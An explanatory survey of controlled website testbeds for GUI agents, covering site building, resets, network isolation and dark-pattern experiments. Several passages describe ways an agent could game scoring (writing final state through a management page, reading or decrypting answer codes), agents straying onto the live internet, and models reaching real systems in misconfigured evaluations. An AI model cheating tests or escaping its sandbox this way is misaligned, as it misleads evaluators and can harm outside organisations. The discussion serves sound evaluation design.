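# Controlled website tests of GUI agents and what they can measure

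## What a controlled website test consists of

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and text boxes that software displays for people. It observes the current page, clicks or types something, observes the result, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Companies already offer such agents for shopping and planning trips. Researchers often study them on websites they build and control. A testbed consists of these websites, the tasks, the recording tools and the method for judging whether a run succeeded.

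Researchers can instead test the agent on a live site, a real public website that they don't control. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids live sites because they block bots with CAPTCHAs and change their content and settings without notice, so two agents tested a month apart do not face the same test. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds cost, safety and privacy to the reasons for simulating. An agent shopping on a live site also makes real purchases.

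### The agent's loop

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, write the loop in one line:

`a_t ~ π(g, o_t, m_t)`

`t` is the step number, and `g` is the goal, usually a sentence from the user. `o_t` is the observation, meaning whatever the agent receives of the interface at that step, and `m_t` is the memory it retains from earlier steps. `a_t` is the next action, such as a click, typing or a scroll. `π` is the policy, the rule that turns the goal, observation and memory into probabilities over possible actions. The `~` means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities. The same agent may therefore act differently on the same page in different runs, so a single run provides only weak evidence.

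An observation can be a screenshot or text. The text can be the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the browser's full tree of the page's elements, or the accessibility tree, a shorter version that keeps the elements relevant to the displayed content, each with its role, text and properties. In WebArena, every element can carry a number, so an agent that receives `[1582] Add to Cart` can click the button with `click [1582]`. An agent working from screenshots can give coordinates instead.

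A language model acts on a website through a harness, the software that passes it observations, executes its actions and sets limits such as the maximum number of steps. Many papers call the harness a scaffold. In practice, `π` therefore describes the model and harness together.

The website supplies the other half of the loop. Zhou and colleagues write it as a function that takes the site's current state and the agent's action and returns the next state:

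`s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)`

The state `s_t` is everything the site holds, including database records that no page displays, and `T` is the site's own code. In WebArena, `T` is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent receives only `o_t`, never `s_t`, and this causes much of the difficulty of web tasks.

### One run, from reset to verdict

For example, a test might give an agent the goal "buy the cheapest kettle without signing up for emails" on a replica site, a shop that researchers built to imitate a real one.

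Before each run, a script resets the site and its database to the same starting state. The customer account has a saved address, a fake payment card, an empty basket and no past orders. Its newsletter field is set to "no". The catalogue holds nineteen kettles, and the researchers know that the cheapest is item 4471, at £16.

The agent's first observation is the home page. It types "kettle" into the search box. The results come back in the shop's recommended order, with nothing under £24 on the first page, and an agent that settled for what it had in front of it would already have failed. This one picks "price, low to high" and receives, among other lines:

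- `[88] link "Kettle descaler, 3 sachets" £4`
- `[91] link "Basic kettle, 1 litre" £16`

The cheapest result for the word "kettle" is not a kettle. The agent issues `click [91]`, adds the product to the basket and goes to the checkout, where the observation includes:

- `[140] checkbox "Email me news and offers" checked`
- `[143] button "Place order"`

This page doesn't list the other kettles or their prices, so the agent can tell only from `m_t` that the basket holds the right product. The only reason to clear the checkbox is in `g`. The agent issues `click [140]`, which clears the tick, then `click [143]`, and ends the run.

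The database now contains one order for one unit of item 4471, and the newsletter field is still set to "no". A checker, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether a run succeeded. Here it is a short program that looks for those facts, and it marks the run as a success. If the agent had not clicked the checkbox, the customer would have got the same kettle at the same price, but the checker would have marked the run as a failure.

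The run produces a trajectory, the ordered record of observations, stated reasoning, actions and results. The stated reasoning, called the reasoning trace, might include a line such as "the user does not want emails, so I will untick this". The trace is useful, but it may not reflect what caused the agent's actions.

The example also involves two other choices, the interface and the mode of the test. The agent used the human-facing interface, the ordinary pages that people use. A shop could also offer a machine interface, a channel for software only, such as an API (a set of commands that other programs can call) or a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to AI models. An order placed through a machine interface might never involve a checkbox. The mode describes who operates the site. It can be agent-only, as in the example, human-only, or supervised,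 where a person oversees the agent.

### What a score is a score of

If the agent passes 40 of 50 runs of the kettle task, its success rate in that test is 80%, but that isn't necessarily a fact about the model.

The 80% result depends on the model, the harness, the site, the task and the checker. Zhou and colleagues define the verdict as a function `r` of the whole sequence of actions and states, and someone has to write that function. If the checker ignored the newsletter field, some of the ten failures would become passes although the agent had done nothing differently. The harness affects what the agent receives. WebArena has an option to pass on only the part of the page that fits in the browser window, and under that setting the agent might have to scroll to receive the checkbox. The site would be easier if the shop sorted by price from the start, and the task would be easier if the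 goal had no email clause.

Readers of leaderboards forget the harness more often than any other part of a test, and there is now decent evidence on how much it matters. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 22 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules for comparing systems). They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.852 on a benchmark about reproducing research code and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks. The web figure is based on only two harnesses and its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the exact value means little, but a different harness could easily change the ranking of models on those tasks. Adding tasks would hardly help, since even infinitely many would raise the estimated reliability of that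 model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, model plus harness, were far more reliable, at 0.935 or above on each of the nine benchmarks in the main analysis.

Experiments on other kinds of agent also suggest that the harness affects results. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept a coding model and its 169 tasks fixed and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded when work stalled. When the model's context was limited, these changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. Neither study tested agents on websites, but the harness probably affects their results too.

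### Ability, tendency and effect

The kettle run as described tests whether the agent can do the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This is hard to apply because the outcome of a run may not show what the agent tried to do. Suppose a run ends with the right kettle and an unwanted subscription. The agent may have missed the checkbox, or it may have noticed it and ordered anyway, and the database looks the same in both cases. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by scoring awareness (whether the reasoning trace mentions the manipulation) separately from avoidance (whether the actions averted it). That helps to the extent that the trace can be trusted.

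If the last five words of the goal are removed, leaving "buy the cheapest kettle", the customer gets the kettle whether or not the box is ticked, and the instructions no longer determine which it should be. An agent's tendency is what it does when several courses of action are open to it. The research literature mostly calls this "propensity", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a subject can do from what it tends to do. Measurements of tendency are harder to apply to a new setting than measurements of capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) objects that most existing indicators only aggregate a bias, with no model relating the trait to the situation as models of ability relate skill to difficulty. If 62 of 100 runs end with a subscription, that is the rate for this checkout, and nobody has a formula for using it to predict the rate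 at another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the less a deployer knows about the conditions an agent will meet, the more the evaluation has to rely on capability.

If 62 of 100 runs end with a subscription when the checkout's subscription box is ticked in advance, that result alone doesn't show whether the tick had any effect. To find out, researchers also need a control version of the checkout that is identical except that the box is empty. If 4 of 100 runs end subscribed on the control version, the effect of the default tick is 58 percentage points. A box ticked in advance is a mild dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards choices against their interests. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports effects in this form for product pages in a replica shop. It argues that evaluations had concentrated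 on whether agents can complete tasks and neglected how they choose.

What counts as a good result depends on which of these a test measures. An agent with a 98% success rate may still strongly tend to accept defaults when nobody forbids it.

### Three ways for the result to be wrong

Researchers group doubts about the result of a controlled website test by three kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes these for trials in which some people get access to an AI system and others don't, and they apply to website tests with little change.

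A test has internal validity if the difference it measures has the claimed cause. If the developer who made the treatment version of the checkout also moved "Place order" above the checkbox, the 58-point difference could come from the button's position, since an agent that finds the button first may never reach the checkbox.

A test has construct validity if its score measures what the researchers say it measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a construct as a trait that a test is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly. If the construct is "respects the user's wish not to get emails" and the score is the share of runs that end with the newsletter field at "no", an agent that crashes on the home page in every run gets a perfect score because the field is still at "no" when the run ends.

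A result has external validity if it holds outside the test. A live shop may put its sign-up offer in a pop-up, or enrol the customer through a sentence in the terms of sale. The replica's 58 points could be sound and still predict little about such a shop. Making the test shop more realistic would not fix a confounded comparison.

### From toy pages to long tasks

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, had crowdworkers write web tasks and demonstrate them with keyboard and mouse on real websites, then stored the network traffic so that agents could practise on an offline approximation. They also introduced MiniWoB, a set of toy web tasks. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, extended it into MiniWoB++ by adding longer tasks, synonyms and shifting layouts. Each MiniWoB++ task has a page of 160 by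 210 pixels and a goal in text, and most give a single reward of +1 or −1 at the end. According to *GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), later benchmarks moved towards realism, with simulated shopping in WebShop and recorded tasks from 137 websites in Mind2Web. Zhou and colleagues then built working sites of four common types and 812 tasks for WebArena, where their best GPT-4 agent succeeded 14.41% of the time, compared with 78.24% for people. Within roughly eighteen months, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), one specialised system reported 61.7%. In 2025 Cherep and colleagues and Tang and colleagues used controlled pages to study behaviour, while other groups built longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 desktop and web tasks, supported by 31 self-hosted sites, that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent at its release in June 2026 fully completed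 20.6% of them. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer and broader web benchmark, two systems share the top score of 62.3%, and the weakest combination of model and harness scores 5.0%.

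## Building the websites

Researchers can build a website they control by installing existing software and filling it with data, writing a replica of a real site, or having language models write the site. These methods differ in cost and realism. They also store the site's state (its orders, messages and settings) in different places, which affects how researchers reset the site and how easily an agent can cheat.

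### Existing software with imported data

WebArena's sites run on software that people also use outside the test. The shop runs on Adobe Magento, an open-source platform for online shops, and another site is Magento's administration side. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and the code-hosting site runs on GitLab. Zhou and colleagues chose these types of site by sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories, which may be why they included a platform for programmers.

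WebArena fills its websites with data imported from real sites, because an empty shop would be useless as a test. The shop has about 90,000 products in more than 300 categories, and the forum has 127,390 posts. The agent's account also has a history on each site. On the shop, the account has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so an agent can look up when the user last bought shampoo.

Installing real software saves researchers from writing a search function, a checkout and a system of permissions. An agent that leaves the expected route still gets working pages, because the software covers most of what a real customer might do. But the result is a typical Magento shop, and an agent that does well there may still struggle on Amazon. WebArena's map site covers only the northeastern United States because of storage limits. And anyone who wants to change one feature of a page for an experiment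 has to find the right place in a large codebase that other people wrote.

In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that controlled sites like these are too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie prompts or network delays. Tests on such sites can't show whether an agent can get past a cookie banner.

Zhou and colleagues distribute each site as a Docker image, a file that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Each image includes the site's code and its filled database. Starting the image creates a running copy called a container, and the agent's actions change only the container. To reset the site, a tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the same image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

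Anyone who downloads the images gets the same shop with the same products, so other researchers can write new tasks without building new sites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reused existing sites this way for tedious tasks, such as collecting large amounts of information from many pages. A single new review or product could change the right answer to such a task.

*WEBDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) instead uses frozen copies of real sites. It has 870 data-analysis tasks on 29 data-rich websites, such as that of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The team preserved some of these sites in Docker containers, so every agent gets the same data. A separate track uses the live versions, where the data can change, so the team records page states and downloaded files to let others check what the agent received. Freezing probably works best for sites that mainly display information, because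 the code behind a feature like a shop's checkout runs on the shop's own servers, where a visitor can't copy it.

### Replicas written for the test

Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn don't release their sites' code, so researchers who want to test agents on similar sites have to build replicas. According to *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), REAL, a benchmark from 2025, has eleven such replicas with fixed snapshots of their content. They have names like Omnizon, Udriver and NetworkIn.

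*WAREX* (2025), which tested agents on all 112 of REAL's tasks, describes the replicas as applications hosted on Vercel, a commercial service. Agents reach them over the open internet, so the tester installs nothing but depends on whoever maintains the replicas. If the maintainers change a page, earlier results may no longer be comparable with later ones, and a tester without a local copy can't return to the old version.

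REAL comes with a program that checks the browser's local storage, where a website can keep a small amount of data on the visitor's machine. If the replicas keep all their state there, a tester can reset them just by opening a fresh browser profile. WAREX used REAL's model-based evaluator for scoring instead of this program, on the grounds that the evaluator was more accurate.

The self-hosted sites in *OSWorld 2.0* include a mail service, a bank and a visa application portal. Writing each from scratch would mean solving the same problems of storage, reset and scoring each time, so the developers wrote one shared base site, with the pages and server code in a single application. They used existing software where it was available, such as GitLab and the teaching platform Moodle.

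The framework stores a site's state as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The kettle shop from the previous section isn't one of these sites, but its starting state, leaving out the catalogue, could look like this:

```
{
  "customer": {"address": "saved", "newsletter": "no"},
  "basket": [],
  "orders": []
}
```

A run then works as follows:

1. The task's author writes the starting state. Each site has a management page where the author can inspect the state, edit it and download the result as JSON.
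2. Before the run, a setup program writes this state to the site and launches the site's container. Another program, a proxy, forwards requests for the site's address to the right container.
3. The agent's browser sends a cookie named `user_id` with its requests. The site uses the cookie to find the state and uploaded files that belong to this run.
4. The agent works through the ordinary pages, as a person would. Its actions change only the state under its own `user_id`.
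5. After the run, a scoring program reads the final state and any uploaded files and compares them with the task's checkpoints. A task has 27.25 of these on average.

In the kettle task, the scoring program would look up the order and the newsletter field in this JSON, without needing a record of which buttons the agent clicked.

The cookie in step 3 lets several agents use the same running site at once. Two agents can work in the same mail service, each with its own inbox, and neither can delete the other's messages. Resetting one run removes its state and uploads without affecting the other run.

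Researchers can also change a website's state while the agent is working. In one task, an agent fills in a purchase order under budget rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. The test then adds messages that raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that never goes back to the chat submits an incorrect order. It would be very hard to time such messages precisely on a live chat service.

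An agent might also be able to cheat through the management page. It belongs to the same application as the pages the agent uses, so an agent that found it and could open it might write the correct final state directly and skip the task. The developers reviewed runs by hand and had coding agents write adversarial tests to look for similar ways to earn credit through files, APIs, browser storage or project metadata.

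A site can also change between releases when developers fix mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* gives each official release fixed version tags for its tasks, websites and other code, and specifies the operating-system images. A correction produces a new release and leaves the old one unchanged. Its developers advise comparing results only within one release. This makes it harder to tell whether agents have improved since last year, but a higher score on a repaired site may be due to the repair.

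### Sites generated by language models

All of these methods take a lot of people's time. Yuan and colleagues estimate that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a small software firm, took about 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. Their own system, WebForge, uses language models for all of the work, with no human annotation.

Yuan and colleagues write the process as a chain:

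`(d, l) → P → W → W* → {0, 1}`

A Plan Agent takes a domain `d`, such as consumer transactions, and a difficulty level `l` from 1 to 3, and produces a task plan `P`. A Generation Agent turns the plan into `W`, a website with a task and an answer. A Refinement Agent improves `W` to produce `W*`, which a Validation Agent accepts (1) or rejects (0).

The Plan Agent uses two language models. One drafts the task at a high temperature, which makes its output more varied. The other, at a lower temperature, checks the logic and rewrites at least 30 to 50% of the draft. The plan also sets seven kinds of difficulty separately, including visual complexity and navigation depth.

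The Generation Agent searches real websites for design references and for data such as images and product information, then writes the pages. The finished site has no server or database, so a tester can run it by opening an HTML file. A shopping basket still works because the page keeps the basket's contents in the browser's local storage.

Without a server, all of the site's files are on the agent's side, including whatever the site uses to recognise a correct result. An agent that reads page code could find the answer there without doing the task. To prevent this, WebForge encrypts the stored data and obfuscates the code (rewrites it so that it still runs but is hard to read). The rules also forbid hints on the site about the task's goal.

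For tasks that require actions, the site computes a code from everything the agent has done, and the agent has to report it at the end. In a WebForge version of the kettle shop, an order for item 4471 with the newsletter box empty would produce the correct code. The defences also include deceptive error codes, so an agent that left the box ticked would presumably get a wrong code that looks just as valid. This neatly solves the problem of the missing database, since the evaluator only has to compare the reported code with the right one.

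These defences make cheating harder, but they probably can't rule it out. The browser has to decrypt the data without help from a server, so it must get the key from the files or from the agent's own actions. A capable agent that can run code in the browser might also extract it.

The Refinement Agent checks the site against a list of quality rules and fixes any violations. It also adds pop-up advertisements, cookie consent prompts and simulated network delays to address the criticism that controlled sites are too clean.

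The main experiments don't measure how much these disturbances lower agents' scores, because Yuan and colleagues compared versions of their pipeline by the share of tasks that passed validation. Running the same agents on the same sites with the pop-ups switched on and off would test this directly.

A pop-up's behavior can also change what a test measures. In a hotel-booking task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a promotional pop-up appears at a random position and keeps moving. An agent that works from screenshots picks the right spot to click, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes some tasks of this type as structurally impossible for current screenshot-based agents. A low score on such tasks therefore reflects the delay between screenshot and click, however well the agent understands the page.

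**Validation.** The Validation Agent opens the site in the same kind of browser that the tested agents will use and follows the intended solution step by step. This can reveal problems such as a button that fails to appear, which the Refinement Agent can't detect because it works on the source code without displaying the page. The Validation Agent rejects the task if the reasoning behind the solution is wrong, if the result doesn't match the stored answer, if the same action fails three times in a row, or if the solution takes more than 50 steps.

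Of the 1,260 tasks the full pipeline generated, 934 (74.1%) passed its own check. A failure rate of about a quarter is tolerable when tasks are easy to generate and failures are easy to discard. On a smaller set of 210 tasks, the pass rate was 59.5% without the second planning model and 51.4% when the researchers also removed the Refinement Agent.

Passing validation means that at least one route leads to the stored answer, but the site may still reject a different, equally correct answer. *OSWorld 2.0* had two people complete every task and checked separately for correct solutions that its scoring would reject. This takes much more work, but it can find mistakes that following a known solution would miss. The validator may also bias which tasks are kept. Because it is itself a browser agent, it could discard tasks that people can complete but browser agents can't, and these would have been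 among the more informative ones.

A site without a server is also limited in what it can imitate. For example, another shopper can't buy the last kettle while the agent is comparing prices, unless someone scripts that event in advance.

### Reset and leftover state

If the kettle shop still had the previous run's kettle in the basket, an agent that did everything right would order two kettles and fail. Leftover state can also produce false successes. If an earlier run had already ordered the right kettle and the checker looked only for such an order, an agent that did nothing would pass.

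Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) found false successes of this kind in their own experiment, reported in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*. They compared ways of showing pages to an agent, using three models on sites from WebArena and VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with tasks that involve images. Some tasks on the forum site ask the agent to subscribe to a forum, and the checker reads the list of subscriptions in the sidebar. The task files include a reset setting, but it did nothing on the forum site, so subscriptions accumulated from one run to the next.

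The researchers identified false successes as runs that passed although the agent had never visited the forum in question, and they found six. Their audit lists 37 successes on the nine VisualWebArena tasks that depend on the sidebar, so about one in six of those successes was false.

The six false successes are less than 1% of the 645 successes in the whole study, but three of them came from runs in which a weak model, Gemma-3-4B, read pages as an accessibility tree. It had only eight successes in those runs, so correcting three was enough to remove a finding. Before the correction, the model did 2.96 percentage points better with the accessibility tree than with an annotated screenshot, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. After the correction, the difference was 1.48 points, and the interval included zero.

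The true number of false successes in WebArena may be higher than the zero that Wei and colleagues found. In one run, the agent did go to the forum, where the page offered "Unsubscribe" because an earlier run had already subscribed. The agent stopped there and passed, and their rule required them to count this as a real success.

Leftover state from earlier runs is a bigger problem when researchers compare two versions of a page. If all runs on the first version come first, the second version starts with everything those runs left behind. Mixing the order of the runs spreads the problem over both versions, but only resetting the site between runs removes it.

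People skip resets mostly to save time. At a minute each, resetting one site before each of WebArena's 812 tasks would take about thirteen and a half hours if the tasks ran one after another. Zhou and colleagues point out that many tasks only ask for information and don't need a reset. That holds as long as the agent only reads, but an agent that misunderstands a question and posts it on the forum has changed the site. It is therefore safer to decide whether to reset based on what the agent did than on what the task asked for.

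Running tasks in parallel saves time but costs memory, because each run usually gets its own complete copy of the software. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, keep one running copy of each application and give every run its own private state. This resembles the cookie in OSWorld 2.0, but it also works for software that nobody designed for testing. They describe what a run reads as:

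`V = b ⊕ δ`

`b` is the original data, which all runs share and none can change. `δ` is the set of changes this run has made, `⊕` means laying those changes over the original, and `V` is the result. To reset, the system discards `δ` and starts again from `b` while the application keeps running.

Resetting a website is difficult because the reset must cover everything that can change. Yan and colleagues separate databases and user files, which the system must preserve exactly, from caches and search indexes, which it can sometimes rebuild with less work than copying them. Temporary resources, such as the connection to a display, can start afresh. If a shop's search index still lists a product that an earlier run added, the reset is incomplete even though the database is correct.

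They report up to 6.2 times as many runs as Docker in the same time, and memory use per environment as low as about a ninth of Docker's. They also report "comparable or improved" success rates, though I expect a careful reader to question "improved".

All twelve comparisons, with four models on three benchmarks, favoured the new system, even though the hosting method shouldn't make an agent better at its tasks. Most gaps were small, but on the desktop benchmark OSWorld one model's score rose from 24.40% to 34.39%. Fewer timeouts on a faster system could explain this, or the two systems may differ in some other way that affects the agent's performance. Either way, researchers should keep the hosting method fixed when they compare agents.

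*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents ten websites and 1,800 tasks, each with a fixed seed, a number from which a program generates the same content every time. Even with the same seed and a perfect reset, two runs may differ because the agent may choose different actions.

The browser can also introduce variation. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, it assigned new identification numbers to the elements in the accessibility tree each time the harness captured a page. These numbers are arbitrary, and users don't see them. When the researchers shuffled only these numbers, one small model chose a different element on 20.0% of steps, and a much larger model did so on 12.5%.

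### Network isolation

A reset restores only the sites the researchers control, and an agent can leave those sites by following a link. The forum in WebArena and VisualWebArena contains posts from Reddit, many of which link to other sites. Wei and colleagues found that between 1.05% and 2.13% of the agents' steps on the forum took place on the public internet, depending on the model and benchmark. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of runs included such a step. On the classifieds site, which is self-contained, two of the three models never left, and the third did so on 0.16% of steps.

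These steps bring back the problems of live sites, and no reset can undo what the agent does there.

Network isolation keeps the agent's browser from reaching sites outside the test. Researchers can run the browser and the test sites on a network with no internet connection, or send the browser's traffic through a proxy that allows only listed addresses. The harness may still need the internet to reach a company-hosted model, so it needs different network rules from the browser. Isolation makes the sites somewhat less realistic, because links that would work on a live forum lead to error pages. Pages that load maps or scripts from other companies' servers may also break.

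A mistake in isolating the test can harm people outside it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents don't indicate how often a shopping agent would do damage, but the same kind of configuration error is possible in a website test. Researchers can check for it before a run by trying to open an outside address from the agent's browser, which should fail.

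Some testbeds leave the internet open on purpose. REAL's replicas are online, so the browser needs at least some access. *OSWorld 2.0* controls the sites that hold the information for a task but lets agents search and browse the rest of the web, which makes long office tasks more realistic. However, search results can differ between runs, and an agent could in principle find a solution online because the developers have published the tasks and recorded runs.

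Open access also creates a risk that an agent will confuse a replica with the original. If the test's mail service were called Gmail, an agent that closed its tab might go to the real Gmail to continue. The developers therefore renamed most of their replicas, calling the mail service MailHub, for example. Renaming also avoids problems with trademarks and phishing.

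## Varying one feature of a page at a time

Once a site resets reliably, researchers can run the same task on a treatment version of a page, which has the feature under study, and on a control version, which doesn't. The goal, model, harness, products and checker stay the same. The effect of the feature on some outcome, such as buying an add-on, is then

`effect = P(outcome | treatment) − P(outcome | control)`

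where `P(outcome | treatment)` is the probability of the outcome on the treatment version. Researchers estimate each probability from the share of runs that end that way.

Suppose the kettle shop offers a £3 descaling kit at the checkout. In the treatment version, the box for the kit starts out ticked, and the agent buys the kit in 40 of 100 runs. In the control version, the kit and price are the same but the box starts out empty, and the agent buys the kit in 25 of 100 runs. The effect of the pre-ticked box is therefore 15 percentage points. In the 25 control runs the agent ticked the box itself, perhaps because a descaling kit is a sensible thing to buy with a kettle. Reporting 40% as the effect of pre-selection would be wrong, because most of those purchases would have happened without it.

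A hundred runs per version is also fewer than it sounds. The standard error of the difference is

`√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.065`

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. With 400 runs per version it would run from about 9 to 21. Published studies tend to run each page only a few times and average over many pages. This can give a decent estimate for the whole collection, but a poor one for any single page.

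Random assignment means that chance decides which version of the page each run gets, and it matters most with people. Someone who has just unticked one box will look out for the next, so each person should normally see only one version, chosen at random so that the careful shoppers don't all end up in one group. An agent usually remembers nothing from earlier runs when it starts a fresh one, so researchers can test it on both versions of every task. They should still shuffle the order of the runs. If all the control runs take place on Monday and the company that hosts the model updates it on Tuesday, researchers can't separate the effect of the update from that of the ticked box. They should also randomize anything else that might vary with the feature. In a test of bestseller badges, for example, they should randomize which product gets the badge. If the badge is always on the first result,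 an agent that always picks that result may appear to prefer products with badges.

The measured effect also depends on the control version. If the control shop sold no descaling kit, no agent could buy one, and the effect would be 40 points. That figure would correctly measure the combined effect of the offer and the tick, but not the effect of the tick alone.

### Ways of changing the page

Researchers who write their own sites can build the difference in. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, made TrickyArena, which has four replica sites: a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site. A tester switches any of 14 dark patterns on or off by adding parameters to the web address. They describe each test scenario as

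`S = (T, W, D)`

with a task `T`, a website `W` and a set of dark patterns `D`. When `D` is empty, the site serves as its own control version.

The LiteAgent study ran 32 tasks without dark patterns, then 88 scenarios with one dark pattern each, running each scenario three times. The main experiment used GPT-4o in six harnesses, and the LiteAgent recorder logged every click. On average, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time. The rate ranged from 12.1% with the Agent-E harness to 72.3% with Skyvern, although the model was the same.

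The lowest rates partly reflect agents that failed before they could fall for the pattern. The agent that comes with WebArena fell for the pattern in only 14.9% of runs, but in 67.2% it neither fell for it nor finished the task. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 such runs from the three weakest agents. In most, the agent got stuck, or failed at an earlier step and so never reached, for example, the checkout with the unwanted warranty.

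Among runs that finished the task, their figures imply that WebArena's agent fell for the pattern about 22% of the time and the agent with the BrowserUse harness about 77%. That gap of about 55 points is at least as large as the gap across all runs, where BrowserUse's rate was 69.3%, so unfinished runs alone don't explain the difference between these two agents. I wouldn't read these rates as clean effects either, because the pattern itself influences which runs finish.

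TrickyArena has a control for task success. Averaged over three harnesses, one dark pattern lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 68.5% to 48.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68.8% to 56.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 65.2% to 56.8%. The 41%, in contrast, is the rate on treatment pages, with no control rate subtracted. The missing control matters for a sponsored product in a list, which an agent might have chosen anyway, but hardly matters for a warranty that the shop adds to the basket unasked, since few agents would look for one themselves.

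In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) wrote a plugin, WebDecept, for the existing shop in VisualWebArena instead of building a site. Each run starts on the shop's normal pages. At a chosen point, such as when the agent reaches the basket, the plugin alters the page in the browser without changing the shop's own code.

The study combined 45 shopping tasks, seven deceptive patterns and two safety instructions, for 630 cases per model. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus. One instruction only warns the agent that websites may not be trustworthy. The other lists rules, such as checking the basket and the total before paying. The violation rate counts only runs that reached the altered page, so an agent can't look safe by failing early. But the rates for two models may cover different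 tasks if one of them reaches the checkout less often.

GPT-5.1 never clicked the standard pop-up. With the short warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked the standard pop-up in 62% of runs and a pop-up that another model had written to suit the user's goal in 100%. With the detailed rules, these rates were still 41% and 89%.

With the short warning, when the plugin added an unrequested donation to the basket, all five models went ahead with it in every run that reached that point. The rules cut this rate to between 11% and 27%. For GPT-5.1, they also cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to 9%, probably because the agent was instructed to stop when something looked wrong, and it usually stopped instead of removing the donation.

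In another scenario, the plugin inflated the total price by 20%. GPT-5.1 proceeded to pay in every run that reached this point, with either instruction. An agent on an honest page should also proceed to pay, so the inflated total had no effect on the agent's behaviour, and the formula gives roughly zero. The 100% violation rate here means that the agent never reacted to the manipulation, whereas a 100% rate for pop-ups means that it always did.

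Shi and colleagues also varied the size of the overcharge. GPT-5.1 violated the rules much less often when the total was 1.5 or 2 times the correct price. This is a good experiment because only one number on the page changes. They also tried different wordings for the pop-up. GPT-4o clicked a fake system update in 62% of runs and a promotion in 53%, but with 45 tasks, that is a difference of about four runs.

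There are no scores for the unaltered shop. GPT-5.1 never clicked the pop-up under the short warning and completed 49% of tasks in that scenario. Comparing the patterns doesn't show whether the pop-up interfered with the other tasks or the agent would have failed them anyway. The test also ends a run as soon as the agent clicks a pop-up or banner, so this rule causes part of the loss in task success.

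**Code injected into live sites.** *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) inserts dark patterns into pages from 55 live sites, including Amazon and IKEA, without changing the sites themselves. A browser extension detects the right page, adds the pattern as the page loads, and records whether the person or agent avoided it. A language model drafts the code for each pattern and a researcher corrects it, which takes about 30 minutes for a good pattern. *SusBench* has 313 tasks and 123 injected patterns of nine types.

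Twenty-nine people took part, along with five agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 (in two harnesses) and an OpenAI model based on GPT-4o. Asked afterwards, 25 of the 29 people thought the patterns came from the sites. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. They avoided confirm-shaming (a guilt-inducing label on the "no" button), fake social proof, forced actions and misleading button styles more than 85% of the time.

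The scoring may explain part of this. An agent counts as having fallen for a preselected option if it leaves the option alone, and for hidden information if it never clicks the text that reveals an extra fee. An agent that ignored everything unrelated to its task would therefore fail on both, but do well wherever falling for the pattern takes a click. The difference between the types is probably real, but it could depend as much on whether falling for the pattern requires a click as on how subtle the manipulation is.

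ABxLab, the framework that Cherep and colleagues used in their replica shop, intercepts pages and changes them before they reach the agent. Researchers can therefore easily vary prices, ratings and persuasive messages without rewriting the shop. Cherep and colleagues found that these changes shifted the agents' choices substantially and in predictable directions. Because the products are available in every version, the rate at which agents choose one on the unchanged page is a meaningful control. A trap that exists only on the treatment page has no comparable rate, since agents can't choose it on the control page.

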